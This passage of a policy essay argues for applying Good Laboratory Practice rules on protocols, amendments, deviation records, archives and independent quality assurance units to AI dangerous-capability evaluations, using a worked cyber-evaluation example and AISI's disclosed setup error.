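The automated grader can't accept responsibility, so a person must. GLP treats laboratory software similarly, and the OECD expects the study director to ensure that the software has been validated and is fit for the study. The task-writing group would be a supplier, so it would not have to follow GLP itself. The OECD asks only that the laboratory's management, with advice from quality assurance staff, check that an outside supplier has an adequate quality system.

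The director's compliance statement should be specific. In it, she might confirm that the evaluation tested checkpoint A with version 2 of the questions and followed the plan, except that the search tool failed in 22 of the 1,500 attempts. She would also state the likely effect of those failures on the score. If nobody had checked how the outside group reviewed its answer key, she would report that too. She would not be certifying that the model is safe to release.

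Now suppose that after 600 answers the training team produces checkpoint B, which the company intends to release instead of A. The elicitation team cannot simply switch to B, because the combined score would describe neither model. If A answers 40 percent of its 600 questions correctly and B answers 60 percent of the remaining 900, that score is 52 percent. The director could finish the test on A and report it as a test of A, or she could start again on B and perhaps keep the 600 answers from A as a separate comparison. Either way, before the change she signs an amendment that gives the reason, and she sends it to everyone who had the original plan.

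If the switch happened by accident, because the harness was set to call whichever checkpoint was newest, it would be a deviation. She would use the logs to separate the two sets of answers and explain the problem in the report. If a product manager asked her after the test to replace "checkpoint A" with "checkpoint B" in the report, arguing that the two were nearly the same, she would have to refuse. The *Kerbio* letter describes much the same request.

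### Blame and release dates

Having a single signatory could give the company a scapegoat. An evaluator who signs for work by five groups, on a schedule set by executives, could take the blame for all of them. The FDA's handling of failures is somewhat reassuring. It addressed the *Mid-Link*, *Huatongwei* and *Kerbio* letters to the heads of the laboratories rather than to the study directors. In each letter, it pointed to violations under several directors over many months and concluded that oversight had failed systemically. It separately cited Mid-Link's management for not making sure that staff understood their jobs.

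An AI developer's evaluators would have less protection, because no comparable inspector would look into who had caused the problem. GLP's division of duties would still help. Management has to supply the people, equipment and time, and the director has to check that it has done so before work starts. If an evaluator asks for two weeks and gets three days, the study's records should include both the request and the answer. The OECD leaves the separate question of legal liability to national law.

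The more serious objection is that the director has no say over when the model is released. GLP directors do not decide whether a drug goes on sale either, but the FDA does not count a study as complete until the director signs the report, so a sponsor that needs the study also needs the signature. AI executives can release a model without a signed evaluation report unless the company's framework or a law requires one first.

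To solve this, the director needs the right to publish an accurate compliance statement with the results. If executives release the model after 600 of the planned 1,500 attempts, the director would report both numbers in the statement, and the executives would have to defend the decision. Giving the director a veto over the launch would probably be a mistake, because the director would then come under all the commercial pressure that the launch attracts and would have a reason to describe an incomplete test as complete. For a similar reason, the executive who approves the release should not also be the study director. The OECD lets laboratories combine some roles case by case, but only after considering workload and conflicts of interest.

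## Written protocols, recorded changes and raw data

When a study director signs a report, she confirms that the study followed its protocol, apart from any exceptions she lists. This means little if the protocol was vague, because almost anything the staff did would have complied with it. GLP therefore specifies what a protocol must contain. It also requires the laboratory to record later changes to the protocol and keep the original observations, so that an auditor can compare the plan with what staff did.

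### What goes into a protocol

The FDA rule lists twelve items for the protocol. Several identify the study and its purpose, the test substance, the sponsor and laboratory, and the animals, including their number, age, strain and supplier and how staff will tell them apart. Others specify the experimental design and how it controls bias, the diet and its permitted contaminants, the doses, the measurements and the statistical methods. The protocol also lists the records that staff will keep and includes the date of the sponsor's approval and the study director's dated signature.

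The OECD's study plan contains much the same information. It adds the proposed dates of the experimental work, the testing guideline the laboratory will follow, and the reason for the choice of animal or cell.

A protocol can leave out routine methods because the laboratory keeps them in **standard operating procedures**, written instructions for jobs such as caring for animals or storing data. The laboratory also keeps every old version of these procedures with its date. An AI evaluation team could similarly write one standing procedure for launching runs and handling crashes, and a short protocol for the details specific to each evaluation.

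Most of the FDA's items have a fairly close counterpart in an AI evaluation.

| Item in the FDA rule | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Test substance, by name or code number | The checkpoint's hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change; which safeguards are on |
| Animals, and how staff identify each one | The version of the tasks or simulated network; a number for each run |
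| Diet and other materials | Harness version, prompts, tools and internet access |
| Dose, method and frequency | Token budget and time limit for each run |
| Design and control of bias | Number of runs; separation of practice tasks from scored ones |
| Type and frequency of measurements | Grading rubric; version of any automated grader; checks by human graders |
| Statistical methods | How the team combines runs into a score; when it may exclude a run; when it stops testing |
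| Records to keep | Transcripts, grader outputs, and failed or discarded runs |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a token budget limits how much text a model can process in one run. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Because the budget can determine the result, reports that the model failed with 10 million tokens and succeeded with 100 million could both be accurate.

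The FDA's list doesn't include the result that would make a product unacceptable, because the agency decides that when it reviews the application. AI developers mostly decide this for themselves, so their protocols also need to state that threshold, and they should set it before anyone has seen a score.

### Amendments and deviations

In the 90-day rat study, the added blood test was an amendment because the study director intended the change, while the missed weighing was a deviation because it was unintended. Under the FDA rule, the signed amendment stays with the protocol. Under the OECD Principles, the study director or a principal investigator describes, explains and dates a deviation, and the laboratory keeps that record with the raw data.

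Storing the two records in different places is practical because anyone using the protocol needs the current instructions, while anyone reading a day's measurements needs to know what went wrong that day.

The FDA distinguishes deliberate changes from accidents less strictly than the OECD does. Its rule requires the study director to authorize all deviations from standard operating procedures, but nobody can authorize an accident in advance, so the director's signature can then only mean that she knows about the accident and has considered its effect. An AI developer would do better to adopt the OECD's distinction, because evaluators could otherwise describe a mistake as a deliberate change.

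The final report has to cover both kinds of change. The FDA requires it to include any changes to the original protocol and to describe all circumstances that may have affected the quality or integrity of the data. If somebody finds an error after the director has signed the report, the laboratory has to issue a signed and dated amendment that identifies the passage and gives the reason for the correction, instead of replacing the file.

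### Raw data and the archive

The FDA rule requires staff to record observations "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink" and to date and sign or initial their entries. A correction must leave the original entry readable and show the reason, the date and who made it. The same applies to computer records, where the history of such changes is called an **audit trail**.

An audit trail can't detect a false first entry, such as the invented animal weights at Mid-Link. AI evaluations have an advantage here because the harness can record the model's actions directly, without a technician copying them down. The more likely problem is that someone deletes a run. If the system numbers every run before it starts, a missing run leaves a gap that somebody has to explain.

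The raw data of an AI evaluation include the full transcript of each run: every prompt, model output, command and reply. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators also keep the logs of any automated grader. They should record the model version, the company serving the model, the settings and the exact version of the code. By the FDA's logic, if a person overrules the automated grader, the evaluators should keep both grades and the reason for the change.

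Evaluators usually can't recreate a lost transcript by running the test again, though a rerun can show whether the result is typical. The network notes that a model's answers still vary at "temperature zero", the setting that should make them most predictable. It also warns that a model's performance may differ noticeably between companies that serve it.

The FDA requires laboratories to keep an indexed archive with restricted access and one person in charge. For a study that supports an application to market a drug, the laboratory must keep the records for two years after approval or five years after submission, whichever is shorter. If the company never submits the study, the minimum is two years after the work ends. These periods would suit AI models poorly, because most models have no approval date. A simpler rule would be to keep records for as long as the developer offers the model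 or cites the result, plus a few years.

For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a reserve sample of each batch of the test substance. In AI evaluation, the equivalent is a copy of the tested checkpoint. Outside evaluators who access a model over the internet can't keep a copy or compute its hash, so the developer would have to do both and let an auditor confirm that it had.

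### A cyber evaluation with one amendment and two deviations

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a small simulated company network without human help. The evaluators have tuned their prompts on a different network. On 2 March the study director signs a protocol with these main entries:

- **Model:** the checkpoint whose hash begins 7f3a, with cyber safeguards off.
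- **Harness:** version 4.2, with a command line and no internet access.
- **Runs:** 40, each with a budget of 50 million tokens. The team completes all 40 whatever the early results.
- **Grading:** a run succeeds if the model copies a marked file from the finance server. A program checks this.
- **Exclusions:** the team excludes a run only if the network fails for a reason that the model did not cause.
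- **Wrong settings:** the team repeats any affected run once and reports both results.
- **Threshold:** 10 or more successes in 40 runs mean that the developer must strengthen its safeguards before release.

Committing to all 40 runs lowers the chance of a falsely reassuring result. Over 40 runs, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent has about a 20 percent chance of scoring below the threshold through luck. If the team instead checks the score after 20 runs, stops if there are fewer than five successes and otherwise continues to 40, that chance rises to about 31 percent, even though every number in the report would be true. A team can still save money by stopping early if the plan contains a rule for it and the analysis accounts for that rule. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable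 enough.

By the evening of 4 March the team has finished eight runs with no successes. In five of them the model was still making progress when its tokens ran out. The director writes an amendment:

> **Amendment 1, 5 March.**
> *Change:* the token budget rises from 50 million to 100 million per run.
> *Reason:* five of the first eight runs reached the limit while the model was still making progress.
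> *Results known today:* no successes in eight runs.
> *Earlier runs:* the team will report runs 1 to 8 separately and begin a new set of 40, numbered 9 to 48. The threshold stays the same.
> *Signed:* study director.

GLP does not require the line about known results. It belongs here because AI evaluators often see scores within hours and could change the plan in response. This change makes the model more likely to reach the threshold, so a reader has little reason to suspect the developer of hiding a danger. If the director had instead halved the budget after several successes, the same line would give the reader reason for suspicion.

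Four days later, the team's daily comparison of the logs with the protocol finds a problem:

> **Deviation 1, 9 March.**
> *Event:* runs 21 to 26 used harness version 4.3 instead of 4.2, because an engineer had installed an update overnight.
> *Likely effect:* version 4.3 shows the model only the first 2,000 characters of each command's output, which probably lowered the score. None of the six runs succeeded.
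> *Action:* the team repeated the six runs on version 4.2 as runs 49 to 54, two of which succeeded, and has turned off automatic updates.
> *Signed:* study director.

The second problem appears in the draft results:

> **Deviation 2, 12 March.**
> *Event:* an analyst excluded runs 31 and 44 as network failures. The logs show that the model had crashed the server, so the exclusion rule did not apply.
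> *Effect:* the draft gave 11 successes in 38 runs (28.9 percent). The correct figure is 11 in 40 (27.5 percent).
> *Action:* the analyst has restored both runs as failures.
> *Signed:* study director.

The harness update would have changed the release decision if the six faulty runs had not been repeated. The result would have been 9 successes in 40, just under the threshold, and a reader could not have told from that figure that any runs were faulty. The mistaken exclusions moved the score by about one point and changed no decision. The director still records them, because staff who quietly drop failures could make a new model falsely appear more capable than its predecessor.

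The final report gives 11 successes in 40 as the main result, describes the amendment and both deviations, and accounts for all 54 runs. An auditor who knows nothing about hacking could check most of this from the logs.

### The setup error in AISI's hardest cyber test

Evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recently disclosed a deviation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, says that AISI built the network with a security firm over five months and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every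 time.

However, an error in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). They had no login credentials, but in effect they started like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for models starting outside the network and models starting with a foothold.

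In GLP terms this was a deviation, and AISI's disclosure covers what went wrong and how it changes the meaning of the result, which are the most important parts of a deviation record. AISI's stated aim in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was to see whether models could find and exploit an attack path on their own. The runs are strong evidence that both Astra models can do this from inside a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The comparison between models probably remains valid, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed.

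A full GLP record would also include when staff noticed the error, which runs it affected and why they kept those runs instead of repeating them. The reason matters because the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, from 10 to 13 November, so repeating the runs may have been feasible. But AISI may have had a good reason not to, such as limited access to the pre-release model.

The design review did not prevent the error, since an engineer can misconfigure a sound design. A quality assurance unit might have caught the mistake by comparing the models' access with the protocol before the first run, but only if the protocol specified the intended access precisely enough to check.

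GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run did not finish, which Thesis9 attributes to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Excluding the run gives 11 successes out of 11, and counting it as a failure gives 11 out of 12, so the choice hardly matters here. It could matter a great deal in a test with a success rate close to the threshold, so the rule for excluding runs should be set before the first run fails.

Other unusual conditions in the test were deliberate. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the models had no internet access. In a separate exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI allowed internet access to give the models the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Internet access would have been a deviation in the first test, but the logs would look the same as in the second, so an auditor needs the protocol to tell whether the access was planned.

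### What the 2026 guidance requires

Evaluators now have several sets of guidance on planning and recording their work. None has the legal force of GLP, and they cover different kinds of tests.

The US standards agency NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of its AI 800-2 guidance, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks for language models. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators following it should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. This is a form of pre-specification, but stating a purpose would not by itself stop a team from changing its exclusion rule after seeing the scores.

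The International Network's document builds on NIST's draft and gives more detail about records. The network, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The network says these evaluators should design the protocol before running the evaluation. If they then adjust prompts or settings, they should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. When they find a bug, they should document it, consider whether to rerun the affected part, and record any remedy.

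Together those records would make a fairly good log of amendments and deviations, although nobody has to sign them. The network is less demanding about fixing the plan in advance. It calls preregistration "best practice" only in its list of terms, where it describes teams approving their experiments, and even a draft results report, before they start setting up the model. Its instructions for running an evaluation do not include that step.

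The scope is also narrow because the network excludes tests of a model's tendencies, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, and studies of how much a model helps people. These exclusions cover alignment evaluations and cyber tests like AISI's, though the network says many of its practices also suit agents.

Researchers who run trials with human participants have stricter guidance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their results with those of the other participants. It recommends that researchers publicly register the protocol and statistical plan before they start, keep a version history, document and justify deviations as they happen, and report how closely they followed the plan. They should also report how many participants they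 excluded and why, and give the results with and without those exclusions. If they have to change a measure partway through, they should report the original analysis alongside the revised one.

These guidelines also set out a level of assurance in which an independent party confirms that the registration was complete and predates the data, which resembles the work of a quality assurance unit. They do not cover benchmarks, and nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines together improves studies. But much of what they say about plans and exclusions would also apply to evaluations without human participants. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a general step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, already combines preregistration with written justification for deviations, partly to expose selective reporting. STREAM also gives credit for registering in advance how the developer will interpret the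 results.

A developer could therefore assemble most of a GLP-style protocol from existing guidance. It would still have to name a person to sign for the plan, the changes and the report.

### Room for exploratory work

Evaluators may object that a fixed plan suits a routine rat study better than an evaluation of a new AI model. Nobody knows in advance which prompt will bring out a capability, and some of the most worrying behavior has surprised the people who found it. A team that needed a signature for every new prompt would probably try fewer of them, and the results would understate the risk.

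The FDA avoids a similar problem by exempting basic exploratory studies, such as those that ask whether a substance has any potential use, from its rule. The network does something comparable by dividing the test questions into three sets. Evaluators experiment freely on a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, then tune their prompts on a set that typically contains 70 to 80 percent of the total. They use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. Under this approach, the director would sign the protocol for the scored runs after tuning had finished, so it would not restrict the search for good prompts.

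Dividing the tasks can leave a small test with too few in the final set for a precise score. With 40 tasks, a final set of 20 to 30 percent would contain only 8 to 12. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a team with few tasks might do better to tune on a different set altogether.

A team could also abuse exploratory labels by deciding, after a model succeeds unexpectedly, that the run was only for debugging the harness. The network recommends tagging each log as a debugging, development or final run. The team should add and time-stamp the tag before the run starts, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the result.

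Exploratory results still count as evidence. If a model breaks into a hardened network during a practice run, it has shown that it can do so at least once, and the developer should report this even though the run can't count toward the final success rate. For alignment evaluations, it makes sense to explore freely until a worrying behavior is found, and then write a protocol to measure how often it occurs. The release decision can rely on both kinds of result, provided that the report identifies which are exploratory.

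### Storing hazardous transcripts

Keeping complete records of AI safety evaluations creates a more serious security problem than it does for most rat studies. When a model succeeds on a biological test, the transcript may contain usable instructions for making a weapon. AISI found that the two Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, so transcripts of such work might help someone attack real software. Nobody can check the result if the developer deletes the transcripts, but too many people may be able to read them in an ordinary company archive.

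GLP's archive rules allow a compromise. The FDA already limits archive access to authorized people and allows raw data to stay elsewhere if the main archive specifically references the location. A developer could store hazardous transcripts in an isolated system and keep only the run number, date, score and file hash in the ordinary archive. An auditor could then confirm that every run has a transcript and that nobody has altered it, and would have to read the dangerous text only for selected runs. Whoever reads it might need security clearance and the right expertise.

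A redacted copy can go to a wider group of reviewers, but it can't replace the original, because whoever removes the dangerous passages might also remove evidence that the grader made a mistake. The redactor should visibly mark each cut and record the reason.

The developer also needs a date for deciding whether to destroy the material, since a file that no longer supports any current claim can still leak. The FDA's retention periods are minimums, and a laboratory may discard records once they expire. For hazardous transcripts, the archivist could review each set when the developer withdraws the model and record who approved its destruction. Small evaluation companies also need a plan for closure. When a laboratory goes out of business, the FDA requires it to transfer its records to the sponsor's archive and notify the agency. For an AI evaluator, the sponsor would often be the developer,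 which may be the only party that has both secure storage and a reason to keep others from reading the files. A government institute would be a better place to keep the records if it can store them securely. AISI reported on 1 October 2026 that it had not finished securing its own dangerous-capability evaluations.

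## The independence, duties and signed statement of the quality assurance unit

Complete records are only useful if somebody compares them with the protocol and the report, which under GLP is the quality assurance unit's job. Section 58.35 of the FDA rule makes the unit responsible for assuring management that each study's staff, equipment, methods, records and controls comply with GLP. The unit inspects studies and reports its findings, but it does not run the studies, correct the data or decide what the results mean.

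### Independent of the study, employed by the laboratory

For each study, the FDA rule requires the unit to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it. A toxicologist can therefore inspect a colleague's study while working on a different one. OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022), number 23 in its GLP series, allows this in small laboratories if the inspector's own studies have no link to the inspected ones and the inspector reports directly to management.

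The OECD also bars inspectors from checking the studies of anyone who has authority over them or is under their authority. Managers can't do quality assurance because they supply the study's staff and equipment, which the unit has to check. If the unit takes on another job, such as maintaining the laboratory's standard procedures, somebody else has to inspect that work.

Under these rules, a member of an AI developer's cyber team could inspect a biological evaluation. But if she had written a harness used for both cyber and biological evaluations, she would be checking her own work.

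The unit's members work for the laboratory and report to its management. This arrangement protects the study against a careless or overoptimistic study director, but much less against managers who want a particular result, because managers appoint the unit, set its budget and receive its findings. A laboratory can hire outside quality assurance staff, and must then state their affiliation in the report, but management still chooses and pays them.

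Reporting to management makes practical sense because management can replace a faulty instrument or assign another technician the same week. A regulator who learns of the problem two years later can only decide whether to accept the study.

### The duties one by one

The unit keeps a copy of the **master schedule**, which lists all the laboratory's nonclinical studies by test substance, with each one's start date, status, sponsor and study director. The schedule makes it harder to abandon a study quietly when the results look bad. An AI developer's schedule would list evaluations by model. If the company started five biological evaluations and reported three, an auditor could ask what happened to the other two, whereas a reader of the model report would not know they existed.

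The unit also keeps copies of all the protocols, so it can tell if somebody has altered one. AI developers could use version control, which records every change to a file, for the same purpose, as long as the evaluators can't rewrite those records.

The unit must inspect each study at intervals "adequate to assure the integrity of the study", but no fixed number of inspections is set. The inspector signs a record of the date, the phase inspected, any problems, the action recommended and taken, and the date of any return visit planned. The OECD distinguishes between inspections of studies, facilities and repeated processes.

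If an inspector finds a problem likely to affect the study's integrity, the unit has to tell the study director and management immediately. If an inspector discovers on the second day of a two-week evaluation that the harness is calling the wrong checkpoint, the team can start again. If nobody notices until the draft report is being checked, the launch may be the next morning, which would leave no time to repeat the evaluation.

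The unit also sends management and the study director periodic status reports that list any problems and the corrections made. In 2016 the FDA asked laboratories whether their units regularly sent such reports and whether anyone found them useful, which suggests it had some doubts about this duty. An AI evaluation that lasts ten days hardly needs its own status report. One weekly report on all the evaluations in progress would probably be enough.

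The unit must also determine that staff did not depart from the protocol or standard procedures without authorization and documentation. It doesn't give the authorization, and the OECD also keeps it from making corrections, because it would then have a stake in work it has to inspect. In the simulated-network example, the evaluation team noticed that an update had changed the harness. The OECD calls such routine checking **quality control**, and it is the study director's responsibility. The quality assurance unit would check that the team made its daily comparisons and that the deviation record covered all six affected runs.

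When the study is over, the unit reviews the final report to ensure that it describes the methods accurately and that its results accurately reflect the raw data. The OECD requires the results to reflect the data "accurately and completely", according to FDA's comparison of the rules. The completeness requirement rules out a table in which every number is right but some of the runs are missing.

When there is a lot of raw data, the OECD lets the unit check a sample, if its procedures specify the sample's size, how to choose it and what to do about errors. In the virology example, the search tool failed in 22 of 1,500 attempts. A random sample of 100 attempts would have about a 78 percent chance of including at least one failure. But a program could search all 1,500 logs for failed tool calls, so an AI auditor should check settings and tool errors in every run. Sampling makes more sense for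 questions that need a human reader, such as whether the grader followed the marking scheme.

The unit's last duty is to sign a statement, for the final report, that gives the dates of its inspections and the dates it reported its findings.

### What the OECD adds

Under the OECD Principles, the unit must also verify that the study plan contains everything GLP requires. The FDA comparison lists no equivalent duty under the American rules. OECD document No. 23 recommends that the unit do this before experimental work begins, check that the plan is clear and consistent, and review amendments in the same way. The OECD requirement would suit AI safety evaluations better, because the unit could catch a missing exclusion rule before anyone has seen a score.

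The OECD expects inspectors to have direct, read-only access to the data. They need to understand the basic concepts of the work they inspect and should ask for specialist help when they need more than that. For an AI developer, this probably means at least one auditor can query the logs without asking the evaluators for an extract.

The unit has to know if the study director changes the report after the unit has inspected it. If a finished report is corrected, the unit has to inspect it again and issue a new or revised statement. Anthropic corrected its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on two dates within 16 days of publication, so under this rule the unit would have had to reinspect it twice.

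Neither set of rules requires the unit to judge the science. In 1978 the FDA agreed with a commenter that the unit "should not attempt to evaluate the scientific merits of the final report". This boundary is fairly easy to apply to an AI evaluation. An auditor can check the sentence "the model failed in 29 of 40 runs" against the logs. If the report adds that the model lacks the skill to attack a well-defended company, the auditor can ask the study director which data support this, but has no special authority to decide whether the claim is correct.

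### Why FDA inspectors don't routinely read the findings

FDA inspectors may see the unit's written procedures and, for each of the unit's inspections, the date, the study, the phase and the name of the person who carried it out. They don't normally see the findings. This policy dates from the 1978 rule, and FDA (2007) restated it, explaining that it is meant to encourage audits that are "candid and meaningful". In 1979, in response to questions from laboratories, the FDA said they did not have to send the unit's inspection reports with their compliance statements.

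The agency can instead ask management to certify in writing that the unit carried out its inspections and that the laboratory followed them up. There are exceptions for litigation, for searches and inspections under a warrant, and for certain investigations of companies that sponsor or monitor clinical trials. The OECD protects candour differently, by letting a laboratory archive the unit's file on a study separately so that it does not pass to the sponsor with the other records.

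The FDA's reasoning is plausible. An inspector who expects a regulator to read every note may write vaguely, or mention the worst problems only in conversation. But when the notes are kept private, an outsider can't tell whether the unit found twenty problems or none, or whether management ignored what it found.

The FDA has moved towards more scrutiny of medical device manufacturing. *FDA inspections* (LeBlanc, 2024), a post on a forum for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency's discussion of its new quality rule, which took effect in February 2026. Many commenters had objected that the rule dropped an earlier exception for internal audits, management reviews and supplier audits. If manufacturers' audits become blander as a result, that would support the older policy, but the change will be hard to measure because the earlier audits were confidential.

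The older policy of keeping the unit's findings confidential is tolerable in GLP mainly because FDA inspectors can examine the raw data and find the problems themselves. Few outsiders can do that at an AI developer, so a developer that copied the policy without the inspections would lack the scrutiny that balances confidentiality. A reasonable compromise would be to keep individual findings private but publish the number of serious ones and how many were unresolved when the unit signed its statement.

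### The FDA's unfinished revision

The FDA's 2016 proposal would have made the unit part of a "GLP Quality System", which the agency defined as the structure, responsibilities, procedures, processes and resources for managing quality in nonclinical studies. Senior managers would have been responsible for establishing and maintaining the system. The FDA explained that it could inspect only a limited number of laboratories and needed sponsors and managers to help ensure that their data were reliable.

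Several of the changes would have brought the unit closer to the OECD model. The unit would have reviewed each protocol before the study started and each amendment before it took effect. When a study involved several sites, one lead unit would have overseen all of it. The unit would have needed access to the master schedule and protocols rather than its own copies, since many laboratories now keep them on a central computer system.

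The FDA also worried that some units lacked the scientific judgment to decide whether results accurately reflected the data. It proposed that they make a more concrete check of whether the report included all the data and matched the protocol, amendments and standard procedures. The unit would also have verified that the final report included both the original and amended versions of each contributing scientist's report, so that reviewers could see if a scientist had changed a conclusion. Such a rule would probably have made it harder for Searle to submit only the more favourable of two pathologists' readings.

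The FDA estimated that its proposal would cost $51.9 million a year and said it lacked the information to quantify the benefits. Seventy-eight commenters had responded by the time the comment period closed in January 2017 (FDA, 2017). Pfizer, Novartis and other large drug companies criticised the proposal and asked for clarifications (Brennan, 2017, *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations*).

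The FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. PolicyRisk's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026) describes a notice of 30 April 2026 that concerned only the paperwork under the existing rule. AI developers looking for a model should therefore treat the proposed quality system as a set of ideas that the FDA has not put into practice.

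### A model statement for an AI evaluation

The statement that the FDA requires gives the dates of the study's inspections but does not confirm that the report is correct. The OECD's version also confirms that the report reflects the raw data. Document No. 23 recommends that the unit sign only if the evidence supports the study director's claim to have complied with GLP, and warns that a regulator may reject a study whose statement is incomplete.

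The following statement applies the OECD's version to the simulated-network evaluation, in which the team made 54 runs and scored 40, and the model succeeded in 11 of the scored runs.

| Sentence in the statement | What the unit vouches for | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We checked the protocol on 27 February and Amendment 1 on 5 March, before each took effect." | Both contained the required details and were clear enough to audit against | Whether the network resembled a real company's, and whether 10 successes was the right threshold |
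| "We inspected the launch of runs on 6 March and reported to the study director and management that day." | The checkpoint, harness and internet settings were correct when the inspector looked | What happened on other days; the harness changed by accident soon afterwards |
| "On 16 and 17 March we compared the settings in all 54 logs with the protocol and read 15 transcripts chosen at random. We reported our findings on 17 March." | Every run had the stated settings, apart from the deviations in the report | Mistakes in the other 39 transcripts that only a reader would notice |
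| "We found no deviations other than the two in the report." | The unit looked for others and found none | Whether there were others |
| "The report accurately and completely reflects the raw data." | The logs support the figure of 11 in 40, and the report accounts for all 54 runs | Whether better prompts or more tokens would have produced more successes |
| "Signed on 20 March by the lead auditor, who took no part in the evaluation." | A named person accepts responsibility and was independent of the evaluation team | Whether the auditor was free from pressure by the developer |

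Readers are most likely to misunderstand the sentence about the raw data, because a signed confirmation that a safety report is accurate sounds a lot like a confirmation that the model is safe. The developer could add this sentence to every statement: "We did not assess whether this evaluation was suitable for deciding to release the model."

The unit also needs to be able to refuse to sign. An AI developer can usually release a model without the unit's signature, so the developer should at least commit to disclosing any refusal.

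### Internal audit and other proposals for AI

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the best-developed argument for something similar inside AI companies. Internal audit is a standard part of corporate governance, especially in finance. Its staff are independent of senior management and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells it about the size of the risks.

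Schuett argues that internal auditors could examine how a developer chooses its evaluations, challenge biased readings of the results and check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. The auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. This role is broader than a GLP unit's, because the auditors would ask whether the evaluations were any good. But they would not necessarily inspect every evaluation or sign its report.

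Schuett also warns that audits create friction and may delay releases, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. From public information, he found no leading AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit function.

A later comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Seven of the twelve received zero on internal audit because their safety frameworks still gave it no role. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company with internal auditors for its accounts could still score zero if its AI framework gave them no role.

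The scores may also be out of date, because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have since agreed under a White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An outside auditor alone would not replace a GLP-style unit. The OECD does not let laboratories count a monitoring authority's visits as their own internal inspections.

There does not seem to be a published proposal that applies GLP itself to AI evaluations, although one may exist outside the main literature on AI auditing. The nearest proposals mostly borrow from accounting:

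- *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body to audit the methods and results of evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office. It would also set standards for outside evaluators' conduct, following the model of the US board that oversees company auditors.
- *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers an interview guide, a chart of who is responsible for what, a scale for rating an organisation's practices, and a report template based on business accounting.

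Some evaluators already do part of the work of quality assurance without calling it that. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how volunteers contribute to a shared collection of tests. A manager reviews their plans before they start coding, and they work in pairs to verify each other's tests on a subset of the data. Reviewers also read logs to make sure that a person or a leading model can complete the tasks. In GLP terms most of this is quality control, because the people who check the tests also build them. These checks are useful, but they can't show whether a developer later ran a test as its report describes.

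### Where a developer could put the unit

Auditors inside the safety team would understand the evaluations and hear about problems early. They could meet the OECD's requirement for independence on paper if they and the evaluators had separate managers below the head of safety. But the head of safety may well help choose the tasks or interpret the scores, and would then be part of the study the auditors were inspecting. The auditors would also be reviewing the work of close colleagues whose deadlines they shared.

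**A compliance or risk function** would put more distance between the two groups, and its staff would have experience keeping formal records. They might struggle to read an agent's transcript or notice that a harness had cut off its output, so the unit would need its own engineers. Some developers may also have no strong risk function to put it in. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

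Reporting to a board committee would give the quality assurance unit the most protection from executives who want to launch a model. But outside directors work part-time and can't promptly fix a broken evaluation harness. If the unit reported its findings only to them, it would lose the main practical advantage of the GLP arrangement, which is that problems go straight to people who can correct them.

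The unit would probably work best in the risk function, with direct access to the board. It would send its findings immediately to the study director and the executive responsible for evaluations, and could take anything unresolved to a board committee. The committee should also have to approve the appointment or dismissal of the unit's head, so that an executive can't remove an auditor for refusing to sign. If the company also has internal auditors, they could periodically inspect the unit. The OECD already expects a laboratory's management to check that the quality assurance programme works, and suggests that anyone who inspects the programme should be independent of it.

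## Inspecting studies, facilities and repeated processes

A developer's quality assurance unit will have too few people to watch every step of every evaluation. GLP laboratories have the same problem, and the OECD lets their units divide the work into three types of inspection. A **study-based inspection** follows one study. A **facility-based inspection** covers the equipment, computer systems and support services that many studies share. A **process-based inspection** checks a procedure that staff repeat in much the same way from study to study, such as dosing rats by mouth.

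| | Study-based | Facility-based | Process-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
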